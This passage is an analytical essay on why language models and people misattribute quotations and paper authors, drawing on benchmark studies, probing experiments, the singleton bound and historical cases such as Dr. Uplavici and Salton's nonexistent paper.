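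Models were less likely to repeat errors that varied at random. With equal numbers of correct and randomly wrong solutions, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a probability of 59%, rather than the 50% expected from copying the frequencies. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one got 36% rather than 20%. This is a second reason to expect models not to repeat misprints, which also vary. People citing Kosterlitz and Thouless made 45 different ones. But people who misattribute a famous saying mostly name the same person, so this reason may not apply to misattributions.

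The parallel isn't exact, because Krestnikov's consistent errors followed a rule that applied to many problems, whereas the false author of one saying is an isolated fact. One of the false rules also fared worse against the truth, for reasons Krestnikov couldn't explain. Another version of the experiment is closer to misattribution. Krestnikov consistently replaced each name in Wikipedia paragraphs with another, so that every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and the models again showed no preference for the original text. All of these models were much smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

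In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 generate 100 references from its weights. References to more-cited papers were more accurate, and those to papers with more than about 1,200 citations were nearly word-perfect. Inherited errors should cluster on much-cited papers, so most of the errors probably weren't inherited, though this evidence is indirect.

Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for some highly cited papers, so a model might well give the wrong page for Kosterlitz and Thouless without having inherited a misprint. A researcher could test for inherited misprints by asking for the reference several hundred times and comparing the wrong pages with the 45 known misprints. An invented page number is unlikely to match one of them, except perhaps one that differs from the correct number by a single digit.

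### Sayings with a popular false author

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. They call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if the model's training text makes it likely. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. For example, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

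Imitation would explain why larger models gave more false answers, since a larger model learns its training text better, falsehoods included. But Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so the remaining ones might have contained wording that happened to confuse large models. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference, and GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend as GPT-3 even though they hadn't used it to select the questions. These results are good evidence of imitation, though they don't show how often each falsehood appeared in the training text.

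Only 16 of the questions are about misquotations, and later papers on making models more truthful print some of the models' answers. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), the unmodified model credited George Washington with "I cannot tell a lie", which the answer key attributes to his biographer, Mason Locke Weems. It credited Plato with "Only the dead have seen the end of war", which George Santayana wrote, and Albert Einstein with the saying that insanity means doing the same thing and expecting a different result. In each case, the model gave the popular false answer. Yet it correctly answered that Marie Antoinette never said "Let them eat cake", so it had learned at least one correction.

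Models sometimes name a wrong author other than the one people usually name. In *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024), Meta's LLaMA 2-Chat credited the line about insanity to Einstein, as people often do, but credited "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" to Mark Twain. People usually credit that line to Sigmund Freud, so the model would have named him if it had inherited the popular error. Twain gets credit for so many sayings that the model may have generated his name without having learned to link him to this one. Marking answers only as right or wrong would count Einstein and Twain as the same kind of mistake. To measure inheritance, the scorer also has to record whether the wrong name is the one people usually give.

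### Models also learn the corrections

When a misquotation becomes famous enough, people write articles to debunk it, and models learn from those articles too. In *REAL* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, answered that people often attribute the insanity line to Einstein but there is no evidence he said it. We can't tell from a single answer whether the model learned this from its training text or whether post-training taught it to be cautious about quotations.

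The same model also replied that people often attribute "You cannot find peace by avoiding life" to Friedrich Nietzsche without definitive evidence. The line comes from the film *The Hours*, and people usually credit it to Virginia Woolf, who is a character in the film. The model had learned the style of a debunking and applied that style to a misattribution it seems to have made up. Attempts to make models more truthful can cause a similar problem. In *Truth Forest* (2023), LLaMA 2-Chat at first quoted Darth Vader as telling Luke "I am your father" in *The Empire Strikes Back*. After researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more truthful, it answered that Vader says nothing to Luke in the film.

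Corrections complicate the frequency argument. Models may now be fairly unlikely to repeat the most famous misquotations, because so many pages debunk them. The risk is probably greater for sayings popular enough that the false name appears more often than the true one, but too obscure for anyone to have corrected them. None of the 16 questions in TruthfulQA was chosen to test this. The test's questions and answers have also been public since 2021, whereas tests of this kind rely on models not having seen the items, as *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) points out. TruthfulQA's creators have since revised it to 791 questions and recommended a two-choice format, according to *DISCO* (2025). True answers to questions about myths often contain a denial, so a model could do well in that format by choosing whichever answer sounds like a debunking. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove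 such clues by writing false answers that also contain negations and hedges.

More recent tests of attribution mostly don't measure whether models repeat human errors. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to attribute thousands of quotations without searching. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, both since superseded, were right about a quarter of the time on one of the two sets and slightly less often on the other. Accuracy rose with the author's fame, as the frequency argument predicts. But the answer key comes from an existing collection of 500,000 quotations. Wherever that collection has the wrong author, a model that repeats the error is marked correct, so the benchmark can't show how often models repeat misattributions.

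When a model searches the web, a single page in its input can outweigh thousands in its training text. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find a phantom reference. ChatGPT confidently answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake, after finding a post by its supposed authors. Results for other popular falsehoods are also mixed. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false news narratives about three-quarters of the time on average.

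Search results about a saying may credit it to more than one person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes an example written to show a model how to check claims. The claim is that Winston Churchill made a well-known remark comparing pessimists and optimists. One piece of evidence credits Churchill, and the other credits a Rev. F. W. Cole of Cardiff. The sample answer judges the claim false because the two conflict. This reasoning is weak because a conflict doesn't show which source is right. The date of the earliest printed version would be more useful than the number of pages crediting each man, which would probably favour Churchill.

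### Counting the false credits

Researchers could test the frequency argument on a model whose training text is public. They could use the quotations marked as misattributed in *QuoteKG* (2022), a multilingual quotation database. For each quotation, they would count how many training documents credit the false author and how many credit the true one. They would then ask the model several hundred times, with search switched off, who said it.

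*HALoGEN* (2025) uses a similar method for other facts. When a model names the wrong university for a US senator, for example, *HALoGEN* checks whether the training text contains the correct university, supports the wrong one, or does neither. It requires a sample of documents to actually support the false claim, because a document can mention both names without supporting it, just as an article debunking the Einstein quotation contains both Einstein's name and the quotation.

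If models inherit misattributions according to how often they appear in the training text, they should usually name the false author when false credits are much more common than correct ones, and rarely when correct credits are much more common. If they name the popular false author just as often when hardly any training documents do, something other than inheritance must be the cause. Some errors of this kind are inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the way developers train models would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

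## Errors in author names when a work is poorly remembered

A model can credit a paper to the wrong people even if every page in its training text named the right ones. When asked who wrote a paper, the model has to generate names, and if training left only a weak link between the title and its authors, other names may be more probable. People also make many mistakes in author names, but often while copying from a page, so their errors tend to look different from a model's.

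### How often people get the names wrong

In *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, Mohta (2008) checked one issue of the Journal of Indian Association of Paediatric Surgeons. Of the 106 references that Mohta could verify, 29 contained errors. The categories add up to 44 errors, most of which (34) concern authors: 22 wrong co-authors' names, 7 wrong first authors' names and 5 wrong numbers of co-authors. Mohta found only one wrong year, one wrong volume and four wrong page numbers. One issue of one journal can't give a reliable overall error rate.

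This may simply be because a reference contains so many names. If a person has a probability e of getting each name wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in a list of k names is:

1 − (1 − e)^k

If the chance e of getting any one name wrong is 5%, a list of six names contains an error about 26% of the time, while a year that is just as easy to mistype is wrong only 5% of the time. The same arithmetic could explain why Mohta found three times as many errors in co-authors' names as in first authors' names, since a paper has one first author but often several co-authors.

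Some wrong names come from the databases that writers import references from. *Types of Errors Hiding in Google Scholar Data* (2022) reports author errors in 53 of 273 Google Scholar records. The records omitted 104 of 565 authors and wrongly added 20.

### Misspelled names and substituted names

A slip usually leaves most of the original intact. A reader who sees "Kigma" can still tell that the author is Kingma.

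Models often get author names wrong in ways that a typing slip can't explain. Niimi checked by hand 100 references that GPT-4.1 had generated from its weights, five on each of 20 topics in computer science. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no real paper. "Self-supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive" is by Liu, Zhang, Hou, Mian, Wang, Zhang and Tang, but GPT-4.1 credited it to Zhou, Li, Wu, Yu and Yi. All five are common surnames in machine learning, so the wrong list looks as believable as the correct one. For "Switch Transformers", by Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, the model put Shazeer first, dropped the other two and added He, Strope, Roy and Wu.

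Models also make small errors in author names. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 got author names wrong in 14% of its references to real works, and GPT-4 in 6%. Most of the errors were minor, such as attaching one author's initials to the next author on the list. But Walters and Wilder counted a work as real only if both the title and the authors matched or nearly matched. The 14% and 6% therefore leave out cases in which the model replaced the whole list, such as the reference to Zhou and colleagues, which would count as fabricated.

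### Which details a model recalls first

Niimi also compared the accuracy of each part of the reference with the paper's citation count. Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors began to become more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until papers had about 1,000 citations.

Niimi's explanation is that titles and first authors often appear outside reference lists, while full lists of co-authors rarely do. For example, "Dosovitskiy et al." names one author and omits the other eleven. This is plausible, but the scoring also made co-authors look harder to recall. The co-author field counted as correct only if every name the model gave matched the real list. A model with a 90% chance of getting each name right would get all six names in a list right only 53% of the time. Scoring each name separately would show how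 much of the difference is due to memory.

The year of publication did not correlate with citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates a year from when the topic was popular instead of recalling the paper's year. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a template with the year 2023. All four of the main error cases that Niimi prints give the year as 2023, but the papers are older.

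To describe how accuracy rises with citations, Niimi measured how similar each generated reference was to the correct one, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, and fitted this curve, where c is the number of citations:

similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(2.36 − 0.523 ln c))

The curve reaches 0.5 at about 90 citations, 0.80 at 1,248 and 0.92 at 10,000. Niimi puts the threshold for near-perfect recall at 1,248 only because the least-cited paper among the near-perfect references had that many citations. Errors also occur above this threshold. "Switch Transformers" had 3,143 citations, and GPT-4.1 still got its authors wrong.

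Overall similarity is also a poor measure of whether a reference credits the right people. A reference to a paper called "Mega" scored about 0.8 despite fabricated co-authors, because the title and first author were right. And because the model chose which papers to list, the sample leaves out papers it would never have mentioned. The study is good evidence that recall improves with exposure, but it doesn't establish a citation count above which author names are reliable.

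### Author errors in open models

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which nine open models generated about 108,000 references on 50 topics in computer science. The researchers requested 5, 10 or 15 references at a time in eight citation styles and checked the results against the OpenAlex database. Another model with web search then rechecked doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them.

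Every model got the author field wrong more often than any other field, no matter how many references the prompt requested. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models when asked for 15 references.

| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 8.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4% | 10.9% | 21.5% | 12.5% |

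The error rate for authors was between 86% and 89% in all eight citation styles, so confusion about where to put initials and commas can't be the main cause. The number of references mattered more than the style. The first two in each answer were the most accurate, and accuracy then dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues suggest that models start with the papers they remember best and increasingly make up the rest.

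Studies of OpenAI's models found author names to be among the more reliable parts of a reference. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on psychiatric topics. Among GPT-4o's references to real works, the author list had the lowest error rate, at 15%. The DOI, the permanent identifier of an online publication, was wrong for 36% of the journal articles. In the study by Walters and Wilder, GPT-4 also got years and page numbers wrong more often than names.

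These percentages cover only references to real works, whereas Chen and colleagues counted every reference, including those to works that don't exist. That explains only part of the difference, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got the title right in 40.2% of references and the authors in 13.1%, so at most a third of the references with the right title can have had the right authors. The OpenAI models probably remembered more, and the rules for matching names may have been more lenient. The finding that models get authors wrong more often than any other part of a reference is therefore reliable for these open models on computer science, but not for language models in general.

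### Internal signs of a wrong name

Chen and colleagues then looked for signs of these errors inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token it processes. The researchers fed the generated references back into the model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the hidden states whether a field was wrong. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong example above a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

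Probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the citation field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, so a probe for wrong authors was almost useless for detecting wrong years or titles. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in different fields separately. But probes transferred noticeably better in a Mistral model, so this separation isn't a general property of language models.

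The author probe may also have relied partly on which names tend to appear in correct references, rather than on whether the model remembers the paper. It scored at least 0.89 at every layer tested, including the earliest, where a model has done little to relate the names to the rest of the reference. A probe that relies on familiar surnames would fail on years. Attaching the same names to papers those people did and didn't write would be one way to test this.

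The researchers also looked for individual neurons whose activity predicted errors. They found 78 for the author field, out of almost 1.8 million candidates, and changed their activity while the model generated new references.

| Change to the model | Correct authors | Correct titles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 76.3% |
| Author neurons switched off | 23.7% | 69.1% |
| Author neurons amplified fourfold | 8.5% | 70.2% |
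| Random neurons switched off | 15.3% | 59.9% |
| DOI neurons amplified fourfold | 23.7% | 80.4% |

The first three rows are weak evidence that the author neurons contribute to author errors. Each condition used only about 100 references, so the improvement from 17.5% to 23.7% amounts to about six more correct author lists, which could be chance. Amplifying the neurons associated with wrong DOIs improved author accuracy by exactly the same amount, although amplification should make errors more common if it has any effect. The five fields together provide better evidence, because amplifying each field's own neurons reduced that field's accuracy in all five cases, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. This supports the claim that the neurons can cause errors, but not the claim that misattribution originates in the 78 author neurons.

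### How many "hallucinated" references are real?

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models. The share that Naser classified as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These are smaller models that newer ones have since overtaken, but Naser's definition of a hallucination is a bigger problem with the figures.

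Software compared each reference with records in three databases and gave it a score out of 100. Title similarity was worth up to 60 points, and authors and year up to 20 each. References that scored at least 80 counted as confirmed and all others as hallucinated. Naser then divided the hallucinated ones by score:

| Score | Naser's label | Share of "hallucinated" references |
|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% |
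| 50–64 | Near miss | 31.0% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% |

Naser had a model with web search check 75 references in the "probable real" group, and 71 of them existed. So more than half of the references in the headline figures are probably to real works. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 reduces the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the rates for the ten models to between 9.3% and 23.8%. The checks also found that 8 of 75 references scoring below 65 were real. If these small samples are representative, the two kinds of misclassification nearly cancel out, and about 17% of all references were to works that don't exist.

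Naser concludes from the table that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them. The biggest group is not evidence for this, because a real paper can score below 80 just because the model shortened its title or omitted some authors. Near misses make up about three quarters of the rest, but many of them may be inventions. A made-up title with a real researcher's name and a year in which that person published can get 40 points before the software compares the titles. It then needs only 10 more to count as a near miss, which it gets if a sixth of the distinct words in the two titles match. Distortion may still be more common than invention, but these scores don't show whether it is.

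The scores are even less useful for measuring misattribution. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors gets 80 points (60 + 0 + 20), so Naser would count it as confirmed. Niimi would count it as partly hallucinated, while Walters and Wilder would count it as fabricated. Error rates from these studies are therefore not comparable unless the references name the right authors.

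Even the corrected 17% reflects more than recall from the models' weights. Naser reports rates of 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for seminal ones, both far above the overall 41.7%. The overall figure probably includes prompts where the models only had to choose papers from a supplied list. When the models did have to recall papers, they were instructed to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight.

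A model that fabricates fewer references can still get the details wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) examined 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave in answers about orthopaedics. Only 7.1% were fabricated, but more than half had something wrong or missing in the title, authors, year, journal, volume, pages or database number.

### The singleton bound

A model that perfectly remembered everything it had read would still make some errors, because its training text doesn't contain every fact. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed how to estimate the number of these errors using singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

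Suppose each statement in the training text says who wrote one paper, and a singleton is a fact that appears in only one statement. If 20% of the statements are singletons, each of those would be new to someone who had read all the others. The next statement from the same source should therefore also have about a 20% chance of being new. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

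A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur, just as it rains on about 30% of the days for which a good forecaster predicts a 30% chance. Such a model must assign facts absent from its training data about the same total probability as they have in real text, which is 20% here. But it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and there are far more wrong author lists than right ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

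With two colleagues, Kalai and Vempala later extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". For a model trained on N examples, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of singletons divided by N, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. With more examples, it approaches 20%.

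Singletons matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from the training text, even if the model gets the singletons themselves right. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple calibrated algorithm that memorises every fact it sees, including singletons, and makes errors only when it generates ones it hasn't seen. Its error rate is no higher than the singleton rate, so a much stronger bound isn't possible in general.

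The original proof makes four main assumptions:

- Each training document contains at most one fact.
- The training text contains no false statements.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- All statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true.

The later version replaces the last of these with a single correct answer to each question, chosen at random and independently of the others. Real text violates the first assumption whenever a paper has a reference list, and the second whenever that list contains an error. Kalai and Vempala chose a simple setting to show that models would make errors even there.

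### Do papers appear only once?

The singleton rate is easy to misread because citations are very unevenly distributed. Suppose a training text mentions 1,000 papers, half of them once and the other half 19 times each. Half of the papers are singletons, but they account for only 500 of the 10,000 mentions, so the singleton rate is 5%. The bound assumes that people ask about papers in proportion to how often the text mentions them. A user who picked papers at random would ask about obscure ones much more often and would probably see more errors.

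Kalai and Vempala themselves raise a more serious objection. They point out that even papers nobody cites usually appear several times, on the authors' CVs, university websites and publication indexes. Singletons should therefore be rare among references, except for very recent papers, and the bound gives no reason to expect models to invent many titles. They suggest that the cause may instead be a model's limited capacity, because its weights have to store so many other facts. Niimi's results fit this explanation, because a model that gets the co-authors wrong for papers with hundreds of citations was almost certainly trained on text that contained their names many times.

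Full author lists are less common than titles, and developers remove duplicate pages from training text, so more author lists may be singletons than Kalai and Vempala expected. But this can't explain errors about papers that hundreds of others cite.

Some unseen facts are also easier to guess than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that if all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a model could make almost no discoveries. They propose that the training data makes some unseen statements plausible, with a probability of being true between α and β. The ratio of true to false statements among the plausible ones a model generates should then be between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for every error.

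Uzunoglu and colleagues tested their theory on materials and DNA sequences, but authorship is also partly predictable. If two researchers have written most of the papers on a method, their names are a sensible guess for another paper about it. A model could often be right about a paper it has never seen, so its error rate could be below the singleton rate. The same guess would also credit those two researchers with other people's papers.

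Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experimental test of the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. On that trend, a singleton rate of 20% would lead to errors in about 10% of the output. The singleton rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error rate, and the exact relationship varied with the model and the data. These results are consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration and the models became less calibrated as singletons became more common.

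The bound also doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished chatbot. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, but post-training can make a model less calibrated and teach it to abstain. But chatbots often answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that three chatbots, when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, gave three different wrong titles, and two also named the wrong university. The different answers suggest the models were guessing, since a common error in their training text would probably have led them to the same wrong title.

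### Weak memory in people and models

Models make more errors about works they have seen less often. Niimi's citation counts show this most directly, and Naser found that all ten models did worse when asked for recent papers than for seminal ones. The error rate was also lower for papers on language processing and AI (26.6%) than for structural engineering (50.1%). Poorer database coverage of recent papers and of engineering could explain some of these differences, but we would expect this pattern if weak memory causes the errors.

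There is less direct evidence about people. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that researchers know lightly cited papers less well than highly cited ones, which should make it harder for them to spot a wrong name. Many machine-learning researchers would notice if somebody credited *Adam* to Kingma and Welling, but few would notice a wrong co-author on an obscure engineering paper. So even if people mistype names equally often in all references, more of the errors should go uncorrected in references to obscure works.

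Human citation errors arise most like a language model's when people write references from memory. Someone who half remembers a paper may supply the name of another researcher in the field, much as a model does. But this probably accounts for a small share of human errors, because most people copy the names in their reference lists from somewhere. Copying can introduce misspellings, such as "Kigma" for "Kingma", but it can't easily replace seven authors with five unrelated people.

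Readers can usually still identify an author whose name is misspelled, but a substituted name credits someone who had nothing to do with the paper. People who can't remember a name can also leave it blank. Niimi instructed GPT-4.1 to do the same with any uncertain field, but the model still credited the paper on self-supervised learning to five people who hadn't written it.

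## Merging two sources into one

A false reference can combine real authors, a real title and a real journal from different works, or put the details of one work in the wrong places. Either poor memory or a faulty record can cause these errors. For example, someone who has only seen an abstract without the author's name can't recall the name by trying harder.

### Dr. O. Uplavici

In 1887 Jaroslav Hlava, a professor of pathological anatomy in Prague, inoculated six cats with stools from people with dysentery, and four of the cats developed the disease. Hlava reported this in a Czech medical journal under the title "O úplavici. Předběžné sdělení" ("On dysentery. A preliminary communication"). Most scientists abroad could not read Czech, so they had to rely on a German abstract, as Dunea (2019) explains in *Dr. Uplavici's studies on amebic dysentery*.

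A Dr. Kartulis, who also studied dysentery, wrote the abstract. Agaimy (2025) writes in *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* that Kartulis left out Hlava's name and moved the other details up to fill the gap.

| Part of the reference | Hlava's paper | Kartulis's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Author | J. Hlava | O. Uplavici |
| Title | O úplavici | Předběžné sdělení |
| Subtitle | Předběžné sdělení | None |

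Hlava's name was in small type, and *hlava* is also a Czech word for a head or a title, which Agaimy thinks may have misled Kartulis. *O*, the Czech for "on", looks like an initial, which probably added to the confusion. Kartulis also mentioned corresponding with Dr. Uplavici, which made the nonexistent scientist more convincing. A well-known medical index in Washington later listed him as "Dr.". Dunea adds that some scientists reportedly visited Uplavici's laboratory, which is hard to believe.

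Clifford Dobell, an English expert on single-celled parasites, discovered the mistake while preparing a bibliography. He wanted to see the original paper, so he obtained a typed copy from a colleague in Prague in 1924 and had another colleague translate it. He wrote the correction as a mock obituary, which described Uplavici as "a pure Czech with a Greek father and a German mother". The father was presumably Kartulis, and the mother the language of the abstract. Dobell published the obituary in *Parasitology* in 1938 and again in *Isis* in 1939. Both versions had the same title and, by coincidence, appeared in volume 30 of their journals, which makes the two references very easy to conflate. Dunea dates the correction to 1939 but lists only the 1938 version.

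An 1892 review of *The Johns Hopkins Hospital Reports* correctly named Hlava of Prague as one of the people who had linked amoebae to dysentery, so Agaimy exaggerates in writing that later English publications universally credited Uplavici. A reader who came across both names could easily have concluded that two people in Prague were working on the same disease.

All the parts of the Uplavici reference came from one paper, so strictly speaking it is not a conflated reference. The people who cited Uplavici didn't have to misremember anything, because they accurately copied a record that had lost its author's name.

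### The paper Gerard Salton never wrote

Gerard Salton was a computer scientist at Cornell and a leading authority on information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. Researchers usually credit him with the vector space model, which represents every document and search query as a list of numbers and finds the documents whose lists are most similar to the query's. Many of them cite a 1975 overview, "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval", that doesn't exist, as Dubin (2004) showed in *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote*.

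Salton did publish two related articles in 1975. Both were about indexing, particularly choosing words that make the documents in a collection look less alike. Their first figure was also the same and showed documents as arrows in a three-dimensional space. Salton wrote "A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing" with Wong and Yang for *Communications of the ACM*, and the other article with Yang and Yu for the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science*.

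Some authors place the nonexistent overview in *Communications of the ACM*. Their references have the right journal and year, but the title has "Information Retrieval" in place of "Automatic Indexing". Others place it in the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science*, and so combine the altered title of one article with the journal of the other. Wong and Raghavan's 1984 critique, "Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval: A Reevaluation", may also have contributed, since its title contains nearly all of the false one.

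Dubin attributes the error to a mistaken belief about the history of the field. Salton didn't describe the vector space approach in print as a model of retrieval until 1979, and only gave a full account of it in 1989. Researchers assumed that the inventor of a model must have published a paper introducing it, and the false title describes the paper they expected to find. Dubin's best evidence is that the researchers who changed the title were citing Salton for the retrieval model rather than the method of choosing index words.

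This explains why the false title seemed right, but not how many authors came up with it themselves. Dubin names ten papers that cite it. Their authors could have made the same mistake independently, since "information retrieval" is the name of the field, or they could have copied one another. Knowing Salton didn't prevent the mistake, since several of the ten papers are by his close colleagues, and two of them, from 1995 and 1996, list him as a co-author. Salton died in August 1995, and Dubin doesn't hold him responsible for either.

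### Remembering a fact but not its source

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, proposed a framework that psychologists still use to explain how people credit the wrong source. Its central idea is that people infer a memory's source from its features, because the memory has no label identifying where it came from. These features include sights and sounds, the time and place, emotions, and traces of the person's own thinking. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that it was on the radio.

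People also judge where a claim came from by what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who might decide they read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This works well unless the source does something unexpected. The Salton error fits this description, because people would expect Salton to have written a paper introducing the model to information retrieval.

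Psychologists widely accept that remembering where information came from is harder than remembering the information itself, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. It is even harder when the possible sources are similar, as with two articles from the same year that share a first author and a figure.

People sometimes credit themselves with other people's ideas by mistake. Brown and Murphy (1989) developed the standard experiment on this *unconscious plagiarism*, which Perfect and Stark (2012) describe in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*. People in a group take turns suggesting answers to a problem. Later each person tries to list only their own answers, and then to think of new ones. Brown and Murphy found significant plagiarism in both tasks, with people listing other members' answers as their own and offering old answers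 as new. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) reports substantially more plagiarism when people took turns with a computer to find words in a puzzle.

Perfect and Stark used a version of the experiment to find out what causes the confusion. Students in groups of four thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. They then wrote down improvements to some of the group's ideas, pictured others, and did nothing further with the rest. A week later they tried to list their own ideas and were told not to guess. On average, they claimed about 0.3 of the 12 ideas from other people that they hadn't considered again, and about 1.4 of the 12 that they had improved. In a second experiment, about improving student life, the figures were 0.6 and 1.6.

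Imagining an idea had no significant effect on plagiarism in either experiment, although it should also make an idea more familiar. Perfect and Stark suggest that improving an idea leaves the same kind of mental traces as inventing one, and that people later mistake those traces for a sign that the idea was theirs. It made no difference whether the students had improved an idea for themselves or for an older person, so personal relevance wasn't the cause. In earlier studies, the effect persisted even when researchers paid people to avoid plagiarism. People also make the opposite error and credit a partner with their own ideas, which is hard to explain as a wish to take credit.

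A scholar who spends months developing somebody else's idea may therefore forget whose it was. This would usually lead to a missing reference rather than a false one. A different set of experiments is more relevant to references that join the wrong parts together.

### Joining parts of separate memories

People can combine parts of separate memories. In *Memory-conjunction errors*, Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran (1992) give the example of someone who has just met a Mr. Gillcrest and a Mr. Rosemond and might call one of them "Mr. Rosecrest". They also suggest that a student who had read about the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Morton might choose "Lofton" in a multiple-choice test.

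In their first experiment, 48 students memorised 24 two-syllable nonsense words. After 15 minutes of an unrelated task, the students circled the words they thought they had studied on a list of 18. Six were genuine, six combined syllables from two different studied words, and six combined a studied syllable with a new one. The students circled 93% of the genuine words and 33% of the recombined ones. They circled recombined words just over three times as often as words with a new syllable.

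The researchers warned another 24 students that some words would mix syllables from the list. These students circled fewer words of every kind, including only 19% of the recombined ones, but the ratio stayed slightly above three to one. The warning made them more cautious but no better at telling which syllables belonged together.

A recombined word has two familiar syllables and the other kind of false word has only one, so students may have circled whatever looked familiar. Reinitz and colleagues dealt with this by testing recall, which made students produce the words themselves. Twenty-four students studied 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear" and then wrote down as many as they could. Thirteen of them still combined nouns from different sentences. They made about 19 of these errors, compared with three that introduced a noun from outside the list. That comparison is somewhat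 unfair, because a student who half remembers a sentence and guesses the rest will naturally choose a noun from the list.

These results suggest that people store a memory as a set of separable features rather than as a single unit. A scholar who remembers a Salton title and a Salton journal as separate facts could combine them wrongly in the same way. But the experiments show only that memory can work like this, and an author with both 1975 articles on the desk could instead have copied the journal from the wrong one.

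### References that models piece together

Language models produce similar mixtures. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they have bought. The model produced "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. No such paper exists, but Niimi traced two of the surnames, the start of the title and the journal to different real publications. The title of a well-known article by Fader, Hardie and Lee begins "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves", so GPT-4.1 seems to have reproduced its first four words and then continued differently.

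Weak memory could explain this reference, but it explains errors about famous papers less convincingly. Niimi found such an error about generative adversarial networks, a method of generating images. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and published "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. The 2020 version alone had 19,612 citations. GPT-4.1 instead cited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives".

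| Part of the reference | GPT-4.1's version | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Goodfellow and six colleagues | Both real papers |
| Main title | Generative Adversarial Nets | The 2014 paper |
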